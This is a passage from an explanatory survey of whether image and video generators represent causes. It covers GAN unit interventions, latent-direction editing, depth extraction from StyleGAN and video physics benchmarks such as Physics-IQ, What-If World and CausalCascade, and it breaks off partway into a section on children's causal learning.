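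Here s_c is 1 at a pixel that shows the object and 0 elsewhere, and the average runs over many images and locations. If trees cover 30% of the tested locations with the units on and 5% with the units off, the effect is 0.25. The group then divides the effect by the share of pixels that the object normally covers, to make rare and common objects comparable. If trees normally cover 10% of pixels, the result is 2.5.

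There are more than 10³⁵ ways to choose 20 units from 512, far too many to test. The researchers instead assigned each unit a number between 0 and 1 that sets how strongly to intervene on it. They adjusted all the numbers together to make the effect large while keeping the numbers small, and kept the 20 units with the highest numbers.

Switching off 20 units removed most of the people, curtains or windows from generated conference rooms, depending on which 20 were chosen. Tables and chairs shrank but rarely disappeared. The same method also repaired faults. The researchers spent about ten minutes picking out 20 units that were active in visibly flawed images. Switching those off lowered a standard measure of the distance between generated and real images from 43.16 to 27.14, while switching off 20 random units left it at 43.17.

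These interventions show that the generator has parts that cause trees to appear in its pictures, even though nobody labeled a tree for it during training.

### What a tree unit says about trees

A photograph of a tree has two kinds of causes. The tree, the light and the camera determine the pixels, and a seed, soil, rain and perhaps a gardener are why the tree is there. A tree unit in a generator, like the unit that adds mustaches, is a cause only of the first kind, and the generator could draw perfect trees without representing what makes them grow.

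Windows were easy to remove from generated conference rooms but as hard to remove from bedrooms as chairs were from conference rooms. Bau and colleagues suggest that the difficulty reflects how much choice the generator has learned to allow, and note that modern building codes require bedrooms to have windows. The code is a cause of the windows in the training photographs, but the generator only needed to learn that bedrooms nearly always have them. Nothing in the network would indicate which bedrooms would lose their windows if a country repealed its code.

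The group's best-known experiment tested where a door can be added to a church scene. The researchers switched on the same 20 door units at one location at a time. A door appeared on buildings, especially where there was already a window or brickwork, and its size, angle, material and style suited the building. No door appeared in the sky or on a tree. The researchers traced the change through the later layers and found that it had a larger effect near buildings than near trees and sky. They could not explain how the later layers suppress the unsuitable doors.

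The generator has more than a store of door pictures. Whether a door appears depends jointly on the door units and the surroundings, and this rule holds in new scenes the network invents. But the rule describes which scenes are likely. A carpenter can nail a door to a tree, and the door will stay there. Likewise, in a structural causal model, do(door on tree) would override the usual reasons why trees have no doors. In the generator, the usual pattern overrode the experimenter's attempt to add the door.

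### Swapping parts between two images

Bau's method can find only objects that the labeling network recognizes. *Counterfactuals uncover the modular structure of deep generative models* describes a method that needs no labels. The method generates two images, replaces the first image's values for one group of units in a layer with the second image's values, and runs the rest of the network on the mixture. If the group controls hair, the result should be the first person with the second person's hair.

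The researchers looked for promising groups by swapping one unit at a time across many pairs of images and recording how much each pixel changed on average. They then grouped units that affected similar areas. They call a group a module if its values can be combined freely with the values of the other units. The features don't have to be statistically independent. A network could have separate modules for skin color and hair color even though the two are correlated, which is one reason to study the middle layers instead of the independent latent variables.

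In a variational autoencoder (VAE), a generative model that learns by compressing images and reconstructing them, the procedure found three groups for celebrity faces, which controlled the background, the face and the hair. When the researchers repeated the grouping on overlapping parts of the data, over 90% of the assignments agreed, but agreement dropped considerably with four groups. A GAN gave similar results. Swapping the face group put one person's features under another's hair without a visible seam.

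The grouping relies on position, however. The celebrity photographs are aligned, so hair is always near the top and background near the edges. A group that controls "hair" might just control that part of the picture. BigGAN is a harder test because it was trained on far more varied photographs. One mix of a koala and a teddy bear produced a teddy bear in a tree, and another produced a teddy bear with a koala's coloring in front of wooden paneling. Few training photographs can have shown either scene, so the network could recombine objects and settings to some extent.

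### Why training may blur the parts

Several of the same researchers later asked whether ordinary training encourages this separation. *A Theory of Independent Mechanisms for Extrapolation in Generative Models* (Besserve, Sun and colleagues, 2021) starts with a toy generator that draws a pair of eyes. One layer marks the position of each eye with a dot, and the next places the same eye shape at each dot. Stretching the layer with the dots moves the eyes apart without widening them, which is how real faces vary.

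Training only compares finished pictures, though, and many other ways of splitting the computation between the two layers give the same picture. In the simplest version of the problem, two numbers, a and b, must multiply to 4. If the true mechanism has a = 4 and b = 1, then a = 2 and b = 2 fits the training pictures equally well, and so does a = 1 and b = 4.

The usual training method, stochastic gradient descent, adjusts a network using small random samples of the data. Noise from this sampling moves the solution among the pairs that fit, and the group showed that it drifts toward a = b = 2. In the eye generator, the same drift leaves both layers with the same mix of coarse and fine detail. Position and shape are then spread over both layers, so stretching one layer distorts the picture.

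The group looked for this effect in a VAE trained on faces by stretching the output of one layer to 1.5 times its width. At an intermediate layer, the eyes moved apart and mostly kept their size, as they should. At a finer layer, the stretch caused slight vertical streaks after 10,000 training steps, and the images were worse after 40,000 more. An added training procedure that pushes successive layers toward independent scales of detail limited the damage.

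The good result at the intermediate layer shows that the drift isn't inevitable, and Besserve and colleagues suggest that the layer's larger number of units may have protected it. Still, the network kept learning to reproduce faces while part of it became less useful for simulating altered faces. Similarly, CausalGAN could draw women with mustaches only if it wasn't trained for too long. Both findings favor building the separation into the network rather than waiting for it to emerge.

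### Editing one attribute changes others

Another way to look for separate parts is to search the latent variables for a direction that corresponds to one attribute. In *InterFaceGAN*, Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020) generated 500,000 faces and used a classifier to score each for age, gender, smiling, glasses and pose. For each attribute, they took the 10,000 highest-scoring and 10,000 lowest-scoring faces and found the flat boundary that best separated their latent variables. Moving a face's latent variables straight across the boundary changes that attribute.

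The edits worked, but they also changed other attributes. In a GAN trained on celebrity photographs, making a face older also tended to make it male, and adding glasses made it older and more male. Age, gender and glasses were correlated in the real photographs, and their correlations in the generated images were very close to those.

Some of this is unavoidable. Suppose an attribute's score is proportional to n · z, where z is the list of latent variables and n is an arrow of length 1 at right angles to the boundary. Because the latent variables are independent standard Gaussians, the correlation between two scores is n₁ · n₂, the cosine of the angle between their arrows. To reproduce a correlation of 0.5, such a generator must have arrows 60 degrees apart, so moving z two steps along one arrow also moves it one step along the other.

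Suppose age is z₁ and glasses are 0.5z₁ + 0.87z₂, where age is a cause of wearing glasses and z₂ stands for everything else. Moving along the age arrow changes only z₁ and raises the glasses score, which is right because older people need glasses more often. Moving along the glasses arrow changes both latent variables and so raises age. This is wrong as an intervention, since putting on glasses doesn't make anyone older, but it is right as conditioning, since the average latent variables of all faces with a given glasses score lie exactly on that arrow.

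Shen and colleagues offer a correction, which is to subtract from one arrow its overlap with the other:

n₁ − (n₁ · n₂)n₂

For glasses, this leaves only a change in z₂, which is the correct intervention. But applying the same correction to the age arrow removes a real effect, because the edited face gets older with no change in its need for glasses. The formula treats side effects and consequences the same way, so someone who knows how aging works has to decide what to hold fixed.

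StyleGAN, a later GAN, first converts its noise into a second set of latent variables. In that second set, the directions for different attributes were almost at right angles to each other, and edits had fewer side effects. Large edits still changed age and glasses together.

### Does the generator have a causal direction?

Bose, Monti and Grover (2022), in *Controllable Generative Modeling via Causal Reasoning*, use such edits to infer which of two attributes causes the other inside a generator. Their method, CAGE, changes attribute A and measures the average change in B, then changes B and measures the average change in A. If changing A has the larger effect, they infer that A causes B in that generator. They also make random edits to check that an effect is larger than chance would produce.

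In a version of StyleGAN adapted to celebrity photographs, changing gender affected mustaches more than changing mustaches affected gender. This matches the arrow in the mustache example, although nobody had supplied a graph. Gender and smiling were correlated in both the photographs and the generated images, but CAGE classified them as causally independent. A generator that had learned only one undivided set of correlations would probably not produce such different results for the two pairs.

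The evidence is weaker than it looks, because an asymmetry can also suggest the wrong causal direction. In the GAN trained on celebrity photographs that Shen's group tested, making a face older barely affected glasses, while adding glasses raised the age score a lot. By CAGE's criterion, glasses would be a cause of age. The asymmetry may be due more to the rarity of glasses in the training photographs, since a small push toward a rare feature may not make it appear.

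Bose and colleagues also tested a generator on Pawlowski's handwritten digits, in which thicker strokes are brighter. CAGE found the right direction, from thickness to brightness. But when the researchers made a digit thinner, the generator kept the image's average brightness about the same by brightening the background. In the true mechanism, a thinner digit is dimmer and the background stays dark. The researchers regard the brighter background as a sign that thickness influences brightness. They may be right, but the influence doesn't match the true mechanism.

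They don't claim that the directions they find hold in the world. They write that the causal structure inside a generator can be "arbitrarily different" from the structure that produced its data.

### Depth, surfaces and lighting

The causes of a picture include the distance and angle of each surface, its own color and the light falling on it. These properties are a fairer test for an image generator than the causes of what the picture shows, because every photograph depends on them in the same way. Bhattad, McKee and Hoiem (2023), in *StyleGAN knows Normal, Depth, Albedo, and More*, looked for them in a StyleGAN trained without depth maps to produce indoor scenes.

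The generator turns a scene's latent variables, w, into an image, G(w). The group left the network's weights unchanged and searched for a fixed list of numbers, d, that could be added to w as an offset to make G(w + d) a depth map of the same scene. A single d worked for every scene, and finding it took under two minutes on one graphics card. Other offsets gave surface angles, surface color without lighting (albedo), shading, and outlines of objects such as beds and lamps.

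The group tested whether the generator could produce any transformation of its images, given a search for the right offset. As a control, they searched for an offset that swaps the left and right halves of the picture, and the generator could not do it. Although they searched for albedo and shading separately, multiplying the two results gave back nearly the original image, as the physics of light requires.

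An invented room has no true depth, so the researchers compared the depth maps with the output of a leading depth-estimation network. StyleGAN's average error was 0.102, against 0.124 to 0.139 for four other models, but it had an advantage because the search for d had used the same network as its guide. On surface angles, StyleGAN did worse than the other models, with an error of 0.083 against about 0.050.

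A test with changed lighting is more persuasive. Relighting a room does not change the angles of its walls, so estimates of those angles should not change either. When the group relit the same scenes in 16 ways, the specialized networks' estimates of surface angles shifted by an average of 8 degrees, while StyleGAN's shifted much less. StyleGAN's representation of surfaces was therefore partly separate from its representation of lighting.

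The experiment shows that depth information is easy to extract from the generator, but not that the generator uses it to draw. Showing that it does would require changing the network's internal representation of depth and checking that the picture changes to match. Li's group ran a similar test with the Othello board.

### Shadows and perspective

If a generator computed each picture from one consistent scene, all the shadows in it would match the same light position. Sarkar, Mai and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Shadows Don't Lie and Lines Can't Bend!*, using images from several text-to-image models, mostly diffusion models. Anand Bhattad, who led the StyleGAN study, is a coauthor.

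The group trained three classifiers to tell generated images from real ones without access to the pixels. One received only the outlines of objects and their shadows, another only the straight lines in the image, and the third only a map of the estimated perspective. To make the test harder, the researchers first trained an ordinary classifier on pixels and selected the images it could not classify.

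The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a classifier rates a random generated image as more likely to be generated than a random real one. On the hard images, the pixel classifier had an AUC of about 0.5, which is chance. A classifier given only the lines scored 0.82 on indoor scenes, and one given only the perspective scored 0.84 on outdoor scenes. In one generated room, two chairs cast shadows from different light sources. Classifiers trained on images from one model, Kandinsky, also worked on images from DALL-E 3, Adobe Firefly and others, but not on those from DeepFloyd.

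Some of the signal may come from differences in composition, such as the number of lines in an image, rather than errors. The group checked this and found that classifying images by such statistics worked better than chance but worse than the full classifiers. The images also come from 2023 generators, so the scores don't show how often current models make these mistakes.

The two studies are compatible, because a network can represent the approximate depth of each surface and still fail to keep distant parts of a picture consistent. Sarkar and colleagues point out that correct shadows require details to be tightly coordinated across the whole image. In the world, one sun causes every shadow in a street, and moving it moves them all. Mismatched shadows suggest that these generators had no single variable for the light that reliably controlled every shadow, and that they had learned how shadows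 look better than what causes them.

Sarkar's group speculates that correcting this will require changes to the generator's structure, such as adding explicit geometric reasoning, and not just more data. Their experiment doesn't test this, since it compared finished models without varying the amount of data.

### Newer results on diffusion and flow models

Most of the experiments on internal parts used GANs, which diffusion models have since replaced for most purposes. A single unit in a large network often responds to several unrelated things, so recent work usually starts with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that learns a large set of features and rebuilds a layer's activity from only a few of them at a time (*Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, 2026). Researchers then look for features that each correspond to one concept.

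*Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (2025) used such features to predict where objects would appear in the finished image. The rough layout was predictable during the first denoising step, with an IoU of about 0.26, and predictions improved in later steps. The layout therefore forms before the details, much as objects appeared in earlier GAN layers than textures did. Prediction alone doesn't show that these features cause the layout.

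Interventions on features do give that kind of evidence. *SAeUron* (2025) reports that earlier researchers had found interpretable features in SDXL-Turbo, a fast diffusion model, and changed its images by intervening on those features. *SAeUron* trains one sparse autoencoder across many denoising steps of Stable Diffusion and uses the features to remove unwanted concepts. *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025) also switches off the features for a concept so that the model no longer draws it. These interventions use better tools than the tree experiment but have the same limit.

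*Causality–Δ* comes closer to examining relations between attributes. It makes small changes to the starting noise of a flow-matching model of celebrity faces and records which attributes change together. Pointy noses and rosy cheeks have a correlation of 0.40 in the photographs' labels, but the noise changes gave 0.16, so the method recovered the relation only in part.

An analysis of the labels had suggested that heavy makeup was a common cause of both attributes. The researchers therefore selected the roughly 1,700 of their 10,000 generated faces in which a nudge barely changed the makeup score, and the correlation fell to 0.04. This is what one would expect if makeup were a common cause, but the researchers stress that selecting faces is conditioning, not intervention. The correlation could also fall if makeup were only associated with whatever links the two attributes, such as the person's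 gender.

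## Whether video generators respond correctly when a scene is changed

An image generator can produce a realistic picture of a lamp and shadows without representing that the lamp causes the shadows. This is harder in a video where someone switches the lamp off, because the shadows have to disappear. Researchers can therefore test video generators in a way they can't test image generators, by changing one thing at the start of a scene and checking whether the right things change afterwards.

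### The claim that video models simulate the world

In February 2024, OpenAI presented its video generator Sora in a report titled *Video generation models as world simulators*, which called scaling up such models "a promising path towards building general purpose simulators of the physical world". *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp et al., 2026) quotes this claim and sets out the dispute over it. Supporters argue that a model can hardly predict the next frame without learning that things fall down, or that juice changes the color of water. Skeptics reply that a model can produce realistic footage by reproducing common patterns. OpenAI conceded that Sora got some basic interactions wrong, such as glass shattering.

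Later in 2024, Kang, Yue and colleagues tested the idea in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*. They trained diffusion models on videos from a simple two-dimensional simulator, in which balls moved at constant speed, collided or followed a curved path under gravity. The models' predictions were almost perfect when the balls' sizes and speeds were within the training range. Outside that range the errors were far larger, and neither more data nor bigger models removed them.

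The errors made new scenes look more like the training data. After training only on fast balls, a model given a slow ball tended to speed it up. After training on red balls and blue squares, a model given a blue ball turned it into a blue square. Kang's group called this "case-based" generalization. The model behaves as if it finds the most similar training example and copies what happened there, whereas a model that had learned a general rule, such as "an undisturbed ball keeps its speed", would apply it to any ball.

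Case-based generalization works well when the training data contain many similar cases, so it can be hard to detect in ordinary use. It matters for causal questions because interventions often create situations missing from the data. But Kang's models were small and learned from a narrow set of simple shapes, much like the transformer that predicted orbits without learning the law of gravity. Models that the group trained on a greater variety of object combinations handled new combinations much better. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest, since current generators learn from far more varied footage.

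### Physics-IQ and its current scores

Motamed's group created a benchmark called Physics-IQ by filming real experiments from three angles. The experiments cover 66 scenarios, such as a row of dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle. A generator receives either the first three seconds of a clip or only the last frame of those three seconds, usually with a short description, and has to produce the next five seconds. In the domino clip, the input ends when the first domino has tipped but not yet touched the second. The dominoes before the duck should fall and those behind it should stay up.

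Four measures compare the generated video with the real one. Spatial IoU measures the overlap between the areas where anything moved at any time in each video, in the same way as the earlier scores for tree units. Spatiotemporal IoU compares these areas frame by frame, so motion in the right place at the wrong time doesn't count. The third measure includes how much movement there was at each place, and the fourth is the average squared difference between pixels.

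Two real recordings of the same experiment never match exactly, so the group filmed everything twice and set the score for a second real take at 100. The best of the early models, from 2024 or before, scored 29.5. Realistic-looking videos were no more likely to be physically correct.

Scores on this original version have since doubled. *Cosmos 3* (2026) reports 59.7 for its largest model when the model continues a three-second clip, and 63.4 when a second model picks the best of several attempts. When the model starts from a single frame, the scores are 43.8 and 48.9.

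However, the original benchmark also measured things other than physics. In *Physics-IQ Verified*, Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) found unclear or wrong descriptions for 69 of the 198 test clips, and irrelevant movement in 59. They rewrote the descriptions, removed the irrelevant movement from the comparison and changed the scoring. The new score divides each overlap between the generated and real videos by the overlap between the two real takes. If the real takes overlap by 0.6 and the generated video by 0.3, the generated video gets half marks on that measure. The final score averages the four measures for each clip, then averages across all the clips.

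The results for OpenAI's Sora 2 show how much a score can depend on things other than knowledge of physics. Sora 2 scored 15.7 on the revised benchmark with the original descriptions and 26.5 with the new ones, mainly because the new ones stopped it from moving the camera. Camera movement changes pixels all over the frame, so the benchmark registers motion everywhere. A single earlier run with the original descriptions, from October 2025, had scored 40.6, and the drop from there to 15.7 is unlikely to mean that Sora 2 lost most of its knowledge of physics.

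Of the six models Rädsch's group tested from a single frame, Grok Imagine Video scored highest, at 34.8. *Get the Next Moment Right* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, November 2026) reported 36.4 for the open model MiniMax H3. When given three seconds of video to continue, MiniMax H3 scored 42.9 and another open model, LTX-2.5, scored 44.7. All of these scores are less than half of what a second real take would get.

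Rädsch and colleagues point out that the benchmark treats one recorded outcome as the only correct one, so it can give a low score to a video that shows a different but equally possible result. It also scores each clip separately, so a model that draws the dominoes falling in every clip, with or without a duck, could still do well on the clips without one.

### What Veo 3 could do without special training

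The strongest case for broad competence came from some of the same researchers. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (2025), Wiedemer, Li and colleagues tested Google's Veo 3 on dozens of tasks it wasn't designed for, giving it only an image and an instruction, with no additional training. It could outline the objects in a picture, show which objects float and draw a path through a maze. Veo 3 solved 78% of mazes on a 5 × 5 grid in at least one of ten attempts, compared with 14% for its predecessor, Veo 2.

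These results are evidence that video models can do more than replay familiar footage, since a maze drawn for the test was not in the training data. They are weaker evidence that the models learn causal structure, because outlining an object doesn't require predicting what would happen if someone moved it. Counting the best of ten attempts shows only what a model can produce, which may differ from what it usually produces. Google's service also passes requests through a language model, which may do part of the reasoning.

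The approach has grown quickly. Rädsch and colleagues mention a later suite with over ten million synthetic clips from 200 tasks, many of them about physical reasoning. *Physics Question Scene Graph* (2026) judges each video with detailed questions about its objects, their actions and the physics. Veo 3 nearly always drew the right objects (a score of 0.98), but often got their actions (0.78) and physics (0.68) wrong. Sora 2's scores were similar, and both did much better than the two open models in the comparison.

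### Real videos played backwards

A video generator might represent causes correctly and still render them badly. *YoCausal* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem because the models don't have to generate anything. The researchers reversed 1,232 real videos and measured whether each model assigned a higher probability to the original or the reversed version.

To compare how probable a forward clip and its reversal are under a diffusion model, researchers add the same noise to both and have the model estimate that noise. A larger error generally means the clip is less probable under the model's learned distribution. If the model has learned that hammers shatter vases, the error should be larger for the reversed clip, in which the pieces fly back together.

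But reversal also makes many scenes look odd for reasons unrelated to cause and effect, such as when a car drives backwards. So the researchers used a vision-language model, which answers questions about images and video, to separate videos in which one event visibly causes another from those in which none does. They then calculated how much more often the video generator favored the forward version in the causal group than in the other group. In a similar task, people watched both versions and said which was reversed.

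The table gives the percentage of videos for which the forward version won, for people and five of the 13 models. Guessing would give 50%.

| | All videos | Causal | Non-causal | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 79.1 | 85.1 | 76.4 | 8.7 |
| LTX-Video-2B | 58.9 | 58.0 | 58.2 | −0.2 |
| Wan2.2-A14B | 54.2 | 55.7 | 50.2 | 5.5 |
| Wan2.1-14B | 53.2 | 54.8 | 48.9 | 5.9 |
| HunyuanVideo | 52.1 | 51.2 | 51.4 | −0.3 |
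| Wan2.1-1.3B | 45.5 | 46.9 | 41.6 | 5.4 |

LTX-Video-2B was the best model at telling forward videos from reversed ones, but it did no better on videos that showed a cause and its effect than on those that didn't. Xie and colleagues conclude that detecting the direction of time is different from understanding causes. They see early signs of causal understanding in the Wan models, whose difference in performance between the two kinds of video is closer to that of humans.

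The last row of the table is a reason for caution. Wan2.1-1.3B has nearly the same difference as the larger models in its family, but it favored the reversed version in most videos, both with and without a visible cause. It was only wrong less often when there was a visible cause. The results also vary by type of video. HunyuanVideo favored the forward version in 86.5% of videos of human actions but in only 25.8% of 500 everyday clips. A model insensitive to the direction of time would score near 50% on both, so some other property of the clips must strongly influence the error.

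If that property is more common in one of the two groups, it could produce a five-point difference without any causal knowledge. The researchers ruled out one candidate, the amount of motion, which is almost the same in both groups. Their ranking of the models also agreed fairly well with people's judgments of which model's videos showed more plausible causes and effects. Larger models tended to rank higher.

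Reversing a video is also not an intervention. Vases break far more often than they reassemble, and a model could learn that from frequencies alone. The test therefore stays at the association level of the causal hierarchy, and Xie's group states that it concerns visible cause and effect, not structural causal models. The method needs access to a model's weights, so it can't be used on closed systems such as Veo and Sora.

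### Two prompts that differ in one physical detail

*What-If World* (Cai, Song and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing interventions. Its benchmark has 319 pairs of prompts, each based on a real frame from a driving dataset or a collection of robot-arm recordings. In one example, a gray van drives alongside the camera car at the same speed. In one prompt, the camera car then accelerates aggressively, and in the other it brakes hard. Neither prompt specifies which vehicle ends up ahead.

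Each pair varies one of six things: the friction of a surface, the material of an object, the position of obstacles, where an action takes place, how forceful it is, or the order and timing of events. A vision-language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judges each video alone and then the two together. For a pair, it checks whether

- the two actions differ as the prompts require,
- the motion matches until the action begins and then diverges in a physically correct way,
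- the background stays the same, and
- the final states differ in the right direction.

The judge agreed with human raters on 82% of decisions, about as often as the raters agreed with each other. The overall score is the average of the four pass rates.

| Model | Access | Physics, single video | Physics, pair | Outcome, pair | Overall, pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine | closed | 70.5% | 42.6% | 45.1% | 51.7% |
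| Veo 3.1 | closed | 69.7% | 40.1% | 44.8% | 50.9% |
| Seedance 2.0 | closed | 74.0% | 28.8% | 32.0% | 41.8% |
| Kling 3.0 | closed | 65.5% | 23.8% | 21.0% | 38.6% |
| Cosmos-Predict2 | open | 55.2% | 18.8% | 14.7% | 32.9% |
| Seedance 1.5 | closed | 58.6% | 20.7% | 26.0% | 32.4% |
| Wan2.2-5B | open | 52.0% | 14.1% | 17.2% | 28.4% |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | open | 64.4% | 12.2% | 10.7% | 27.0% |
| CogVideoX1.5-5B | open | 42.5% | 10.7% | 11.3% | 22.7% |

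The overall score overstates how well the generators respond to changes. A generator that returned the same clip for both prompts would score 25%, because it would keep the background constant and fail the other three checks. The open models average only 27.8%. The outcome column is more informative, and there the best system got the right result in fewer than half of the pairs.

Cai and colleagues emphasize the gap between single and paired scores. A model might produce a smooth, realistic stop for both "brake gently" and "brake hard", but with the same stopping distance, so each video would pass if judged alone. Such failures occur, but in most failed pairs at least one video was already visibly faulty. Both videos passed every individual check in only 314 of 2,871 cases (nine models on 319 pairs). The checks covered whether the model carried out the actions, kept the scene stable and avoided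 impossible motion. In those 314 cases, the final outcome was wrong just 8.3% of the time.

The scores also varied with what changed. On average, the models got the outcome right in 40.4% of pairs that changed the force of an action, 14.2% of those that changed surface friction, and 7.4% of those that changed an object's mass, the lowest figure. A light object and a heavy one can look the same in the first frame, so the prompt is the only clue to the difference. The researchers suspect that the models respond more to visible cues than to hidden physical properties.

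When the timing of an action changed, no model got more than 25.6% of the outcomes right. In one scenario, a car speeds up either before or after the car in front does, which should leave very different gaps between them. The videos showed the acceleration in both cases but ended with almost the same gap.

### Chains of collisions

Changing one thing in a scene should affect some later events and not others. Suppose two rows of dominoes stand side by side and someone removes a domino from the middle of the left row. The left row should now stop falling at the gap, and the right row should fall exactly as before. A generator that ignores the missing domino gets only the left row wrong, while one that invents a new scene whenever its input changes may get both wrong.

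In *A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called CausalCascade from 50 simulated scenes in which one event sets off others, such as a ball that starts a chain of collisions. They made 2,832 altered versions by deleting, moving or resizing one object, or by changing its mass. They then reran the simulator for each version to record what would have happened after the change, which real footage can't show.

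The group tested nine open models on the 50 original scenes. Each model received the first frame and a description of the scene that did not reveal what would happen. The average spatial IoU was 0.194, but the average frame-by-frame IoU was only 0.043. The best model, Wan2.2-I2V-A14B, scored 0.312 and 0.080. The generated videos partly matched where things moved but barely matched the timing.

A row of dominoes that falls correctly but half a second late would get a low frame-by-frame score, and nobody could predict a long chain of collisions to the exact frame. The researchers therefore shifted, stretched and compressed the generated videos in time to match the simulation. This raised the average score from 0.043 to 0.063, so timing alone explains little of the mismatch.

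The group selected 225 pairs of scenes, each with an original and an altered version. The "Effect" score measures whether motion appeared or disappeared where it should have, and all nine models scored low for every type of change. Some produced nearly the same video after a change that should have affected it. The "Preserve" score measures whether motion that the change should not have affected stayed the same, and even the best scores were only about 0.25 to 0.30.

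The low Preserve scores may reflect errors the models already made on the original scenes, rather than wrong changes in response to the alteration. The best spatial IoU on the original scenes was 0.312, so the models often put motion in the wrong place there too. If a video of the original scene gets the right-hand row of dominoes wrong, there is no correct motion to preserve.

Li and colleagues also identified the first error in each of 90 generated videos. In 76 of them (84.4%), the first error was that the scene did not stay consistent or that an expected event did not happen. In the other 14, it was in how events led to one another, in their order or in how the chain ended. They conclude that the main obstacle is maintaining a stable world with persistent objects.

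Their categories may undercount causal failures. If a ball vanishes on its way to the dominoes, the model has failed to keep track of an object. But if the ball hits the first domino and the domino stays up, the missing event is an effect that the model failed to produce. A video that goes wrong at the first step also provides little evidence about whether the model could have handled the later ones.

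CausalCascade and YoCausal included no closed systems, so What-If World is the best evidence of the three about leading commercial generators. Its closed systems averaged 43.1%, against 27.8% for the open ones, so the low scores on CausalCascade probably understate what the strongest systems can do. What-If World dates from the spring of 2026, so none of the three benchmarks covers a closed system released after that.

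### Video models that receive actions

What-If World describes the action in a text prompt. The model learned from captions that describe what a video shows, so a prompt is a form of conditioning. In ordinary footage, drivers often brake hard because something is in front of them. A model that has learned this association may respond to "the car brakes hard" by adding an obstacle, which would be a reasonable guess about the video but the wrong answer to what braking does. What-If World tries to catch this error by checking that the background stays the same.

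Action-conditioned models receive an action, such as a movement of a steering wheel or a robot arm, as a separate input. Google DeepMind's Genie uses this approach to generate interactive environments, and the survey *World Models* lists it among the field's milestones.

Conditioning a model on recorded actions is not necessarily equivalent to intervening. If a driver brakes only for things the camera can see, the current frame accounts for the driver's reasons, and the model can learn what braking does. If the driver also brakes when a siren sounds behind the car, the model may learn that braking makes ambulances appear. Data from a robot that moves at random would not have this problem, because nothing in the scene affects its choices. Action-conditioned training is therefore more likely to teach causal effects than training on ordinary footage, but its success depends heavily on how people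 or machines chose the recorded actions.

Another difficulty is that an action may change only a small part of the picture, so a model can have a low average error even if it ignores that change. *CAER* (2026) compares a model's predictions with and without the action to find the parts of the scene that the action affects. In those parts, it gives more weight to interactions that the model has not yet learned.

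*Twin Rollouts* (2026) proposes a way to generate a counterfactual. The usual first step is to infer the noise, but researchers can skip it for a video that the model generated because they already have the exact noise. They can return to the moment of the action, change the action, and have the model continue with the same noise. Differences between the two versions then come from the action, not a new random draw. The paper leaves a full-scale test to later work, and the method can only show what would have happened according to the model.

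### Missing knowledge or poor rendering

If a generated video shows a cup hovering after someone removes the table, the model may not have learned that unsupported objects fall, or it may have learned this but failed to show it. The finished video looks the same in both cases, but several kinds of experiment can help to distinguish them.

If a video generator fails only because it can't predict what will happen, describing the whole chain of events in the prompt should solve the problem. CausalCascade tested this. When the prompt left out the future events, the models averaged 0.193 on a set of questions about whether the right events had happened in the right way. When the prompt included the full chain, the average rose to 0.325. The frame-by-frame overlap rose only from 0.043 to 0.067.

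The description helped, so the models had been failing to infer some of the events without it. But most of the deficit remained when the prompt left little to infer, so the models also had trouble producing events it described. The best-performing model on motion, Wan2.2-I2V-A14B, gained much more on the questions, from 0.252 to 0.532. Its remaining errors may reflect poor rendering or a lack of detailed knowledge of motion that a short description can't supply.

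Liu and colleagues compared 100 videos from each of two generators with the real recordings in Physics-IQ Verified. They found that in most failures, an event was missing or something else happened in its place. In one video, a ball that should have rolled down a glass panel went back onto the table, even though the objects were well drawn.

The group then used a language model, GPT-6 Astra, to plan the next event. They turned the plan into a rough sketch of the motion and used the sketch to guide the generator for one short clip at a time. If the event did not occur, the system tried again. From a single frame, this raised the score of one generator, Wan2.2-VACE, from 23.8 to 32.4, and the score of a stronger one, MiniMax H3, from 36.4 to 38.4. The gains are consistent with the generators lacking predictions that the planner could supply. But the system also sketched positions and discarded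 bad attempts, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from planning the right event.

A second approach is to look inside the model, as researchers have done with image generators. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) runs the denoising process backwards from real videos to find the internal states the model would have passed through. Those states distinguished physically plausible videos from implausible ones, even for laws that the model's own videos violated. This supports the view that the models encode more about physics than their videos show.

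As with the depth maps from StyleGAN, this does not show that the model uses the information when it generates. The decoder might also be detecting some visual oddity of impossible videos instead of the physics. *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (2026) addresses part of this by using a physics simulator, which gives the exact value of each quantity, such as speed, that the researchers look for in the network. Both papers also investigate whether the internal representations affect what the model generates. *Why Do Video Diffusion Models Violate Physics?* (2026) searches the network's attention mechanisms for the source of the errors, starting with the part through which the prompt influences the video.

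Poor rendering should mostly affect things that are hard to draw, such as splashing water, but the models in What-If World did worst with mass, and a heavy block is no harder to draw than a light one. This suggests that the models haven't learned how mass affects motion. However, a change in mass may also have a less visible effect on the outcome than a change in force, and small effects are harder to draw accurately and to judge.

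A better test would change something that is not visible in the first frame but has an obvious effect later. Suppose a ball rolls toward a row of dominoes, and the prompt says either that it is solid steel or that it is hollow and as light as a balloon. Any current generator can draw dominoes both standing and fallen, so if the light ball knocks them all over as easily as the steel one, poor rendering is unlikely to explain the error. A researcher could then find the part of the network that represents the ball's mass, if there is one, and lower the mass directly. If the dominoes then stayed up, the model would have the causal link but would have failed to apply it to the description in the prompt.

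## Learning causes by experiment in people and in models

The benchmarks for video generators test what a model predicts after someone else has changed a scene. People also change things themselves to find out what happens, starting in infancy. Researchers disagree about whether a learner has to act to learn causes.

Data can include other people's interventions, as Lampinen's group pointed out. So even if causal learning depends on interventions, it may not matter who carries them out.

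### Why an intervention can separate causal graphs

*Causal Models and Cognitive Development* (Gopnik, 2021) describes a toy with two gears and a switch, which the psychologist Alison Gopnik's student Laura Schulz built to study causal learning in preschoolers. If both gears spin when the switch is on, the switch might drive gear A, which drives gear B. It might drive B, which drives A. Or it might drive each gear separately. Both gears spin in all three cases, so watching the complete toy can't show which is correct. Taking off one gear at a time settles the question by showing whether the other gear still spins without it.

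| Mechanism | Gear A removed: does B spin? | Gear B removed: does A spin? |
|---|---|---|
| Switch → A → B | No | Yes |
| Switch → B → A | Yes | No |
| Switch → A and switch → B | Yes | Yes |

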